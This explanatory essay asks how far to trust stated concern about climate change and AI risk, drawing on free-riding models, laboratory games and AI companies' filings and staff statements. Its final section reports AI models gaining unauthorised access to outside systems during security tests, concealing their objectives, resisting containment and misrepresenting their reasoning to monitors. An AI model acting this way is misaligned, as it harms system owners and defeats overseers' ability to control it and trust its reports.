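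A government with no concern about the climate would be just as likely to keep such a pledge as a worried one, so keeping it is no evidence of concern. An unconcerned government would be much less likely to impose costly cuts, so those are evidence of concern even if they fall short of a target. The ambitious target adds little evidence by itself, because announcing one requires little sacrifice. An observer should give more weight to the 30 million tonnes and whatever the government gave up to achieve them.

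That amount is harder to measure than a missed target, because nobody can observe what a country would have emitted without its policies. It also needs adjusting for each country's circumstances. India's emissions may rise by 47% between 2021 and 2035, but the average Indian emits far less than the average American, and a poor country may promise little because it lacks money rather than concern. Britain and Canada have fewer such excuses. Both have promised much more than Russia and are cutting emissions faster, but neither has adopted policies that would fulfil its promises.

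## Why a government that believes the warning may still fall short

Britain and Canada both accept climate science and have well-staffed ministries, yet neither is on course to keep its climate pledges. One explanation is that their leaders may not believe what they say about the danger. Economists usually point instead to *free-riding*, which means leaving others to pay for a benefit that everyone shares. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, note that people widely regard it as a key obstacle to effective climate policy. Free-riding can make a government do far less than its beliefs seem to require, and a simple model shows how much less.

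### Ten countries that all believe the warning

Suppose *n* countries each choose how far to cut their emissions. A country that cuts by *a* pays (*c*/2)*a*², so each further unit costs more than the last. It might begin by closing its oldest coal plants and end up having to replace its steelworks. If the danger is real, every unit that anyone cuts saves each country damage worth *D*. The country gives the danger a probability *p*, so its expected payoff is

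*pD × (the total of all countries' cuts) − (c/2)a²*

One more unit of its own cuts is worth *pD* to the country and costs it *ca*. A government that considers only its own country stops when the two are equal:

*a = pD / c*

If the governments could bind one another to a joint plan, they would count what each unit is worth to all *n* countries, and each would cut

*a = npD / c*

If ten countries with *D* = 10 and *c* = 1 are all certain that the danger is real (*p* = 1), each cuts 10 when it acts alone, but they would do best jointly if each cut 100.

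| What the countries do | Total cut | Benefit to one country | Its cost | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten act alone and cut 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| All ten follow the joint plan and cut 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| One cuts 10 while the other nine cut 100 | 910 | 9,100 | 50 for the one that cuts 10 | 9,050 for the one that cuts 10 |

Every country is more than five times better off under the joint plan than when all ten act alone. But if one government abandons the plan, it gains another 4,050 and each of the other nine loses 900. Unless they can hold one another to the plan, all ten have reason to abandon it.

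Suppose one of these countries cuts 10. Its government is certain of the danger but counts only its own country's losses. An observer who assumes that it counts the losses of all ten countries, as the joint plan does, will solve 100*p* = 10 and wrongly conclude that the government gives the danger only a 10% chance.

Belief still matters in this model, since a government that thought the danger only 50% likely would cut 5 instead of 10. But a cut of 10 could come from either a certain, selfish government or a doubtful, generous one.

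Spending on flood defences can help to distinguish free-riding from disbelief, because a sea wall, like Shell's taller gas platform, protects its builder whatever others emit. If a government makes weak emissions cuts but spends heavily on preparing for a hotter climate, that suggests free-riding. The comparison works best for defences built with future warming in mind, because a low-lying country like the Netherlands needs dykes in any climate.

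The model also predicts that large countries will do more than small ones. If three of the ten merged, their common government would count damage of 30 from each unit of emissions instead of 10, and would cut 30 in each of its three regions. Real countries do not fit this prediction very well. Sweden taxes carbon dioxide at more than $100 a tonne, while the United States, with about thirty times as many people, has no national carbon price. Sweden gets most of its electricity from dams and nuclear reactors, so a high tax is easier for it to bear. Even so, free-riding cannot be the only thing that determines how much a country does.

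### Leakage

When one country cuts its emissions, it can cause emissions to rise elsewhere, which economists call *leakage*. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) describes two ways this happens. If only some countries limit emissions, high-emitting factories may move to countries that don't. And when the countries with limits burn less coal and oil, the price of those fuels falls, so other countries burn more.

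Suppose that for every unit a country cuts, others emit an extra *λ* units. The world's emissions then fall by only 1 − *λ*, and a country acting alone cuts

*a = (1 − λ)pD / c*

With *λ* = 0.3 and the other numbers as before, a government that is certain of the danger cuts 7 instead of 10. Global emissions fall by only 4.9, because the other 2.1 leaks to other countries. The joint plan still calls for 100, since emissions can't leak if every country takes part. An observer who used that plan as the standard would now conclude that the government gave the danger a 7% chance.

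Leakage is a convenient excuse for inaction, because a steel company can always warn that a carbon tax will drive it abroad. A government that truly worries about leakage can try to prevent it, for instance by charging importers for the carbon dioxide that foreign factories emitted. But a government that doubts global warming might also want such a charge, to protect its own steelmakers. A government shows concern more convincingly if it makes its own producers pay too. The European Union used to give free emissions allowances to industries that faced foreign competition, but it is now withdrawing many of them as it phases in a charge on imports, so those industries will also pay more.

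### Experiments in which players knew the risk

Nobody can measure what a government privately believes, but experimenters can tell people exactly how large a risk is and then see what they do. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes a game that 400 students played for money at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The instructions did not mention climate change.

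The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten poker chips costing 10 cents each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each player. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost about €15. Each player also had €20 that could not buy chips but could cover this loss.

Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding. In two versions of the game, players knew the threshold was 150 chips. In the other two, it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel picked the number after players contributed. Ten groups played each version.

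| What players knew in advance | Average proposed total | Average sum of pledges | Average contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss of €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

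Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. When players were uncertain about the threshold, they proposed and pledged slightly more than when they knew it, but contributed about half as much.

When players know the threshold, they have an incentive to contribute. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players contribute 15 each. The tenth can spend €6 to contribute 15 chips, or keep the €6 and lose €15. Contributing is the better choice, and each player can see that the others face the same choice, so they have good reason to trust one another. Two groups failed with a known threshold, and in each of them a single player had contributed far less than promised.

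When the threshold is uncertain, no player's contribution is decisive. Once the group has contributed 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. An expensive chip costs its contributor €1 and brings them 20 cents, including the 5-cent payment, but it is worth €2 to the group. If all ten players contributed everything, each would leave with €30, compared with an average of €16 if nobody contributed.

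By this calculation, a purely selfish group would have contributed nothing, but these groups averaged nearly 80 chips. More than a third of the players contributed exactly ten chips, the number of cheap chips each had. Even if every player had done so, the group would have reached only 100 chips, too few for any chance of avoiding the loss.

Narrowing the uncertainty helps only if it becomes small enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, explain that theory predicts cooperation when uncertainty is below a sharp dividing line and failure when it is above. With the stakes of the 2012 game, the line falls at a range of about 16 chips. If the threshold lies within a narrower range, contributing an expensive chip reduces the player's own expected loss by at least as much as the chip costs. Climate scientists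 could therefore locate a dangerous threshold much more precisely without changing what a self-interested government does. Still, players in experiments generally cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

### Testing "pledge and review"

Under the Paris Agreement, governments also review one another's progress on their pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg's 2016 experiment tested whether such reviews make people contribute more. The 195 players, again students in Magdeburg, formed groups of five. Each player had 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones, at the same prices as before, so a group had 100 chips. If a group contributed 50 or fewer, every player in it lost €20. The chance of this loss fell steadily as contributions rose above 50,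 reaching zero at 100.

Each group's target was the median of its members' proposals. Players then made pledges and contributed in two rounds. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two rounds, or at the end.

In every version, average pledges fell short of the average target, and contributions fell short of the pledges. The 39 groups set an average target of about 91 chips and pledged an average of about 85. Groups that set the maximum target of 100 contributed 70 on average, and the rest contributed 59.

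Reviews raised targets and pledges more than they raised contributions. Contributions were highest in the groups that graded at the end, at 19% more than in the groups without reviews. An increase of that size would reduce the chance of the loss from 84% to 62%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Players who were about to be graded on their promises had a reason to promise more. Those who graded at the end marked down people who had pledged a lot and contributed little.

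Barrett and Dannenberg also paid players €1 for correctly guessing how much the others would contribute, so players had a reason to report what they really expected. Other things being equal, players who expected one more chip from each of the others contributed about 0.8 of a chip more themselves. Many players seem to have been willing to contribute their share if others did, but they often gave up when others did not. In the six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.7 of the five players contributed next to nothing in the first round, and more cooperative members then held back in the second.

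### What the shortfall in the laboratory rules out

The experimenters told players the size of the loss and how its probability depended on their contributions, and checked that they understood. After the 2012 game, players' average estimates of the threshold and the loss were close to the true averages, so disbelief cannot explain why they contributed so little. But someone who saw only the contributions, 151 chips from some groups and 77 from others, might well have concluded that the groups contributing 77 did not take the danger seriously. Barrett and Dannenberg see a similar puzzle in climate diplomacy, where countries agree on a goal but "act as if they were blind to this risk".

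When the threshold was uncertain, about four in five players contributed less than they had pledged, and many said they had chosen their proposals to encourage others. A player who exaggerates a pledge to persuade nine strangers to contribute may still be sincerely worried about losing €15. Similarly, a government can exaggerate what it intends to do about climate change without exaggerating how dangerous it thinks climate change is, so a broken pledge is better evidence of exaggerated intentions than of exaggerated concern.

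These experiments show that an actor can fully believe the warning and still fall short, but they cannot show that governments believe it. The experimenters also chose payoffs that made free-riding profitable, so some shortfall was to be expected. Governments negotiate repeatedly over decades and can reward or punish one another in ways the students could not. They also answer to voters and industries at home, and some political scientists think these domestic pressures are the real obstacle.

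### Winners and losers at home

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that distributive conflict drives climate policy. This is a struggle within each country between those who would gain from the policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies and the towns that depend on them. If fear of free-riders were the main obstacle, they reason, governments would respond to one another's efforts and do little without a treaty to restrain free-riding. Their review of countries' climate policies supported neither prediction.

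Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of free-riding make neither prediction, so the failure of both is not evidence about whether free-riding matters. The ten-country model supports them. In that model a country cuts *pD*/*c* whatever the others do, because their cuts do not appear in the formula. It also cuts 10, rather than zero, without a treaty. If one country leaves a climate agreement, this version of the free-riding theory predicts that the others will carry on as before.

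In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) were not persuaded by Kennard and Schnakenberg's defence. Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the models, but a theory that allows for unilateral action and for indifference to what others do is harder to refute. For the same reason, its supporters cannot cite weak climate policy alone as evidence for it.

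More direct evidence comes from how countries respond to one another. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) uses data on about 200 countries from 1990 to 2024 and finds that a country tended to pass more climate laws in the year after other countries had passed more. A separate comparison of 40 to 50 countries found the same pattern in how strict their policies were. Some models of free-riding predict the opposite. They assume that each further cut in global emissions is worth less than the last, so a country should do less when others do more.

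Melnick also looked at two American elections. If countries free-ride in this way, Donald Trump's victory in 2016 should have led others to do more, and Joe Biden's in 2020 to do less. Other countries' lawmaking hardly changed after Trump won, but after Biden won, the chance that a country adopted a climate law in any given month rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%. This result is hard to interpret because governments were also planning their pandemic recovery and updating their Paris pledges around then. Melnick allows for trends over time and treats the findings as tests of an assumption, not as proof of cause.

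Voters don't seem to free-ride on other countries' climate promises either. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten high-emitting countries. People became more supportive of ambitious policy at home when they heard that a foreign government had made an unconditional pledge, but not when they heard of a conditional one. If they had wanted to leave the work to others, the unconditional pledge would have given them no reason to become more supportive.

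Melnick attributes this to governments learning from one another. Nobody knows in advance whether a shift to clean energy will pay off, so when one country invests heavily, others take that as a sign that it might. Governments still have a reason to free-ride, and which effect is stronger depends on how hopeful a government is and how risky the investment looks. In the ten-country model, imitation has the opposite effect to leakage. If each unit that a country cuts leads others to cut half a unit, *λ* is −0.5, and a government certain of the danger cuts 15 instead of 10.

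On the learning account, a government can also hold back because it doubts the remedy. It may accept that the planet is warming and still suspect that subsidies for clean energy will waste money. Such a government should become more willing to act as it sees other countries' investments succeed. A government that doubts the danger might also copy those investments, but only where clean energy is profitable in its own right.

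Melnick, drawing on Kennard and Schnakenberg, notes that distributive conflict within a country is compatible with free-riding between countries, so both can hold a government back at once. Suppose a government gives the costs of climate policy four times their ordinary weight because coal miners live in districts it needs to win. In the model *c* becomes 4. Even if the government is certain of the danger, free-riding reduces its cut from 100 to 10, and domestic politics reduces it further to 2.5.

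A government that is slow to give up coal may fear its miners or doubt the science, and whether it tries to compensate those who would lose out helps show which. In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038 and set aside up to €40 billion for its mining regions. A government that thought coal did no harm to the climate would have had little reason to spend so much on ending its use, although it might also have wanted cleaner air. Exemptions can also be evidence. A government that believed the science but was under pressure from industry would probably exempt the best-organised industries and regulate the rest, whereas a sceptical one would have no reason to regulate any of them for the climate's sake.

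### Distant benefits, short terms and weak administration

Three other obstacles can reduce a government's cuts without changing what it believes. The table shows the effect of adding each one separately to the model in which ten countries act alone, with no leakage and no extra weight for the losers. The last column gives the probability that an observer would wrongly infer if they judged the cuts against the joint plan of 100.

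| Obstacle | Assumption | Cut achieved by a government that is certain of the danger | Belief the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except free-riding | As before | 10 | 10% |
| Discounting | The damage would come in 75 years, and the government discounts the future by 3% a year | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| Turnover | The next government has an even chance of scrapping the policy before it does any good | 5 | 5% |
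| Weak administration | Only half of the effort the government pays for has any effect | 2.5 | 2.5% |

Discounting has the largest effect here. At a discount rate of 3% a year, damage of 10 in 75 years counts as about 1.1 today. At 1% it counts as about 4.7, so a modest disagreement about how to value the future can look like a large disagreement about the science. A review that Hurlstone co-wrote lists discounting between generations among the factors that affect cooperation on climate change.

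A government's treatment of other slow problems, such as nuclear waste or the cost of future pensions, helps show whether it discounts the future heavily. Sea walls are less useful evidence because their benefits may also be decades away. Many finance ministries publish the discount rate they use for public investments. If a government plans railways at 3% but its climate policy makes sense only at 10%, discounting cannot fully explain that policy. A government that discounts the future should also do more as the damage gets closer, even if scientists have learned nothing new.

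**Turnover** discourages policies that impose burdens before the next election but bring benefits only several elections later. American climate policy has reversed with each recent change of party in the White House, so an administration there has good reason to doubt that its rules will last. A government that believes in the danger can make its policies hard to undo, as Britain's Parliament did in 2008 when it required governments to set legally binding limits on emissions years in advance. But such a law is also an easy way for ministers to look serious while leaving most of the work to their successors. Their actions in office, while they still face the political consequences, are better evidence of how seriously they take the danger.

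**Weak administration** matters most in poorer countries. A government may pass a good law against forest clearing but have too few inspectors to enforce it. In the model, a government that expects half its effort to be wasted also makes only half the effort, so it achieves a quarter of what a capable government would. If a government struggles just as much to collect taxes or run schools, weak administration is a reasonable explanation for its missed climate targets. The explanation is less convincing when results change quickly with the party in power. In Brazil, annual clearing of the Amazon roughly halved between 2021 and 2024, after a president who favoured enforcing forest law replaced one who did not. The state had been able to enforce the law much more than it did.

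Canada had a working carbon charge on the fuel that households buy, and returned most of the money to them. Mark Carney ended the charge in March 2025, on his first day as prime minister, saying that it had become too divisive. Neither weak administration nor disbelief in climate change plausibly explains the decision. Carney had been the United Nations envoy on climate finance, and in 2015, as governor of the Bank of England, he had warned that the worst effects of climate change would come too late to worry most people in power. Shortly before a general election, he dropped the carbon price that voters saw at the petrol pump but kept the one for large industrial emitters.

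## What AI developers say in public, to investors and inside their companies

Exxon had a strong commercial reason to play down global warming, because a worried public might demand limits on oil. AI developers have reasons both to warn about the risks of AI and to keep quiet about them, which maktheir warnings harder to interpret.

A company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that the model is powerful. Many of the researchers it wants to hire worry about the danger and would rather work for someone who shares that worry. If a government responds by requiring expensive safety tests, a large developer can pay for them more easily than a small rival.

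But a company that raises alarm also invites rules that bind it, gives quotations to anyone who later sues it, and may put off customers. It can also lose business by taking a stand on how governments use AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute set Anthropic against one of the world's largest buyers of technology, though it was not about human extinction.

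### How far a warning should move an observer

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company does or does not believe its technology could cause a catastrophe. The company then makes an admission that could damage it, for instance that it doesn't know how to make its next product safe. If 30% of companies that believe in the danger would admit this, but only 3% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the observer should now be 91% confident that the company believes in the danger. A general warning that AI could be catastrophic is less damaging to the company. If 80% of believers and 40% of disbelievers would give one, the ratio is 2, and the observer's confidence should rise only to 67%. These percentages are illustrative.

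| Statement | Believers who would make it | Disbelievers who would make it | Confidence if the company makes it | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly admission | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |
| General warning | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |

The last column shows that silence is also evidence. Most believers would keep a damaging admission to themselves, so its absence only slightly lowers the observer's confidence that a company is a believer. A company that never gives even a general warning is more likely to be a disbeliever, because most believers would have given one.

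If an oil company had admitted in 1990 that its product was heating the planet, the admission would have belonged in the first row. The right row for an AI developer's warnings depends largely on how many developers who don't believe in the risk would give them too. An observer might start out 50% confident that a developer believes in the risk, and expect 80% of believers to warn of it. If warnings were such good advertising that 80% of disbelievers also gave them, a warning would leave the observer's confidence at 50%. If warnings were so damaging to the developer that only 10% of disbelievers gave them, a warning would raise it to 89%.

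### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics on the left have long argued that AI executives talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful and to distract from the harm those products already do. The Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made similar arguments. One of the best quotations for the charge comes from Sam Altman, who predicted in June 2015, while helping to found OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world but that "there'll be great companies" before it did.

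Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down the danger of AI, though one would expect them to talk about it more if doing so were good for business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities. That year Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Elon Musk is the main exception.

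This is a good reply to the claim that the whole industry invented the danger, but the specialist developers could still have done so. Microsoft and Amazon had little to gain from frightening anyone because they already had customers, staff and lobbyists. A new company that needed attention and recruits had more to gain. The dismissals don't show that the danger is small either, since these executives also had money at stake. Some of them may even accept the danger in private. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly thinks that AI could replace humanity and regards efforts to prevent this as prejudice in favour of our own species. In the earlier inequality, Page would assign a substantial probability, *p*, to the harm but a small value to the loss, *L*.

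Altman's public warnings softened as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he expected that humanity would not go extinct, and in a 2024 essay the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. This change is consistent with the marketing charge if alarm mainly helps young companies, but also with a worried executive having acquired investors and regulators to reassure.

Public warnings then grew stronger again. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out in *The Adolescence of Technology* to map the risks of powerful AI and make a plan to defeat them (Amodei, 2026). He also cautioned against "doomerism", by which he meant believing that disaster is inevitable or thinking about it in a quasi-religious way. By the autumn Altman was praising a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

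By then, bankers were preparing Anthropic to sell shares to the public. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that no bank handling such a sale would want headlines about human extinction just before it, so the warnings in those weeks were unlikely to be a stunt. This argument is persuasive about the timing of particular statements, but less so about Anthropic's general reputation, which the company built over years. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) observes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's main selling point. A customer who thinks AI is dangerous has more reason to pay for a supplier known for caution.

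On this account, Anthropic advertises its own safety, and the danger makes the advertisement persuasive. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, and its co-signatories attacked the company on these grounds the day before its shares began trading. They object that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself and escapes human control, yet races to build such AI first. They do not accuse it of inventing the danger. Critics who call the warnings hype and critics who call them true but unheeded thus agree that the company profits from its reputation, but disagree about whether there is anything to fear.

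The evidence on whether developers use alarm to obtain favourable rules is mixed. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a draft AI bill that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 was stronger in some ways than a bill already under discussion and weaker in others. It would also have overridden a good deal of state law. A company might want that to escape stricter rules, or because it sincerely preferred one national standard to many local ones.

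In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin, a critic of Anthropic, alleges that the company's representatives discuss the problem of controlling AI in public, but differ little from OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk when they talk to government officials. If true, this would count against the regulatory motive, because a company trying to scare governments into burdening its rivals would emphasize the risk to officials more than to the public. Samin's explanation is that the public warnings attract idealistic staff. Outsiders cannot check the conversations on which the allegation rests.

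### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus describing its business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the sentence that attracted the most attention, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

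Anthropic words this carefully. It reports that some people have this concern but does not say whether its directors share it, limits the concern to AI that companies develop or run without appropriate safeguards, and gives no probability. Amodei has been much more direct. Nolan reports that he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the 2023 interview that made this range well known, however, Amodei was describing a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which need not mean extinction.

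Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes the danger of extinction seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing, and in the passive voice. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible, and so played down both the danger and how much it would sacrifice for safety.

American law gives companies good reason to be accurate in a prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement misstates something important or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

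Companies have learned to be especially careful not to describe a past event as something that might happen. Facebook once warned investors in an annual report that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Shareholders sued, alleging that the company already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let much of their case proceed.

For this reason, the most informative statements in Anthropic's filing are often about the past. According to ABC News, the company told investors that people had been able to get around its safeguards and might be able to again, and that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

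*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) also reports that four of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

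These disclosures are good evidence of what happened but weaker evidence of what Anthropic expects to happen next, because a company that thought the incidents trivial might still have disclosed them to avoid a lawsuit.

The same law encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. A company may have to pay if it leaves out a danger that later materialises, but it usually loses nothing by including an unlikely one. Courts are also more forgiving of an optimistic forecast if the company printed specific warnings beside it. Anthropic accordingly warned investors about extinction, along with losing key staff, running short of computing power and facing local opposition to data centres.

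The length of a company's risk warnings is weak evidence of its concern. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, about four and a half times as many as in Meta's. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no comparable reason to discuss human extinction, used 50,400. SpaceX, which builds rockets and competes with Anthropic in AI, used 38 pages for its risk factors, compared with Anthropic's 93, according to Ortutay.

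The sentence about existential risk is more unusual. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in a filing of this kind. But Anthropic could hardly have left the subject out. Seven weeks earlier, one of its own senior researchers had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and an investor who lost money could have asked why the prospectus didn't mention it. Suppose that, in this position, 95% of companies that believed in the risk and 80% of those that didn't would have included such a sentence. An observer who had put the chance that Anthropic believed in the risk at 50% would then raise it to only 54% after reading the sentence. Anthropic had settled on similar wording by late September, when it showed a draft to a small group of partners, according to Rediff's *Anthropic's prospectus warns of AI's 'existential risks to humanity'*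 (2026).

Liability also does little to stop a company from understating the chance of extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Investors' lawyers care about the smaller disasters that would lower the share price. Before the filing appeared, State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. The prediction was largely right. Ortutay quotes the company warning that a serious incident at any developer could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which "could adversely affect our business".

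A few passages come closer to admissions against a company's own interest. Anthropic acknowledged that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended might decline, and that it warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. A company that wanted only to advertise a powerful product would have little reason to volunteer that it might lose the ability to test that product properly. But if Anthropic knew this, it had to disclose it, so the admission is better evidence that the problem exists than that the company is frank.

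Unlike an ordinary company, Anthropic also had a reason to mention extreme dangers because it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If the directors later delay a profitable model because it is unsafe, having mentioned these dangers will make it harder for shareholders to claim they weren't warned.

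OpenAI's prospectus would make a useful comparison. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named the law firms working on the company's offering documents in September 2026. If OpenAI's lawyers used nearly the same sentence about existential risk, that would suggest the wording was becoming standard legal protection, and readers could learn even less from it about either company. Differences in how the two companies describe their own test results would be more informative, because lawyers cannot copy those descriptions from a rival.

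### Do insiders fear more than the companies admit?

Exxon's briefings on global warming circulated among managers with an instruction not to share them outside the company, whereas people at AI companies have made some of their most alarming statements on social media under their own names.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on the first stage of training models, resigned and left the industry. Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in the year for its reputation for safety and told *The Wall Street Journal* that the work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors kept advancing. Coxon left a well-paid job weeks before an expected share sale, which is strong evidence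 that Coxon believed the warning but much weaker evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believed.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, estimating the chance at above 10% within the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Hubinger admitted Anthropic has no plan yet. According to State of AI, the missing plan is for superintelligence, and Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

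Hubinger said this in public while still employed at the company, just before it sold shares, so the statement is close to the costly admission in the first row of the earlier table. It could have embarrassed Hubinger's employer and reduced the wealth of anyone holding its stock. But the "we" is Hubinger's, and, as before, it is unclear whose belief counts as a company's.

Hubinger cited Anthropic's risk report for the risk from current models. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the expected harm from known cases of misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, was low. It thought severe, pervasive misalignment that had gone unnoticed was "very unlikely". But if such misalignment existed, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. Risk can be low today and the chance of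 extinction within a decade can still be one in ten if later models are much more dangerous than current ones.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now seem to worry about their companies' unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. They also said that in internal tests these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy human monitors.

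Outsiders can confirm part of this account. An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years, so the companies do have models much stronger than the ones they sell. They have been more willing to show what these models can do than to publish the tests in which the models were hard to control.

It is harder to tell how common the fear is. If the two companies employed 10,000 people between them and only 1% thought the models too dangerous to release, that would still be 100 people, several times as many as Mills needed. Alarmed employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Some of Mills' sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

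In the replies that Mills prints, neither company denied the report. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Both companies concede in these replies that the worry is reasonable, but only their conduct can show whether they will slow down or hold back.

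Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that those executives would put profits first. The first accusation would mean that executives underestimated the probability of danger. The second could be true even if they agreed with the staff about that probability, because they might still release the model if waiting seemed too expensive.

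Amodei's answers have varied with the occasion. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) recounts a television interview that September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, who writes as So8res and campaigns against building superintelligence, reports that Amodei changed the subject to Coxon and came closest to answering when he described the chance that things go wrong as not all that high. Some people would call ten per cent "not all that high", even if others would find it intolerable, so Amodei did not necessarily contradict the earlier estimate. But viewers who knew only the interview would have come away less worried than readers of Hubinger's post.

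The table arranges these statements by audience.

| Speaker | Audience | Stated concern |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, earlier estimate | Public | 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Television viewers | Chance of things going wrong "not all that high" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Social media | Above 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the decade; no plan yet for superintelligence |
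| Anthropic, August 2026 | Readers of its risk report | Low risk from the models it covers |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Investors | Others' concern about existential risk; no probability |
| Unnamed staff, November 2026 | A reporter | Strongest unreleased models may be too dangerous to release |

Exxon's advertisements cast doubt on a danger that its scientists accepted. Anthropic has acknowledged the danger of AI to every audience in the table, so it does not have the same gap between public statements and internal views. It may have a smaller gap over how urgent the danger is, since the prospectus is milder than Hubinger's post and the unnamed employees sound more alarmed than their executives. That gap would matter if the employees are right about the unreleased models, because investors and regulators need to know about a present failure of control much sooner than about one that might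 happen in ten years.

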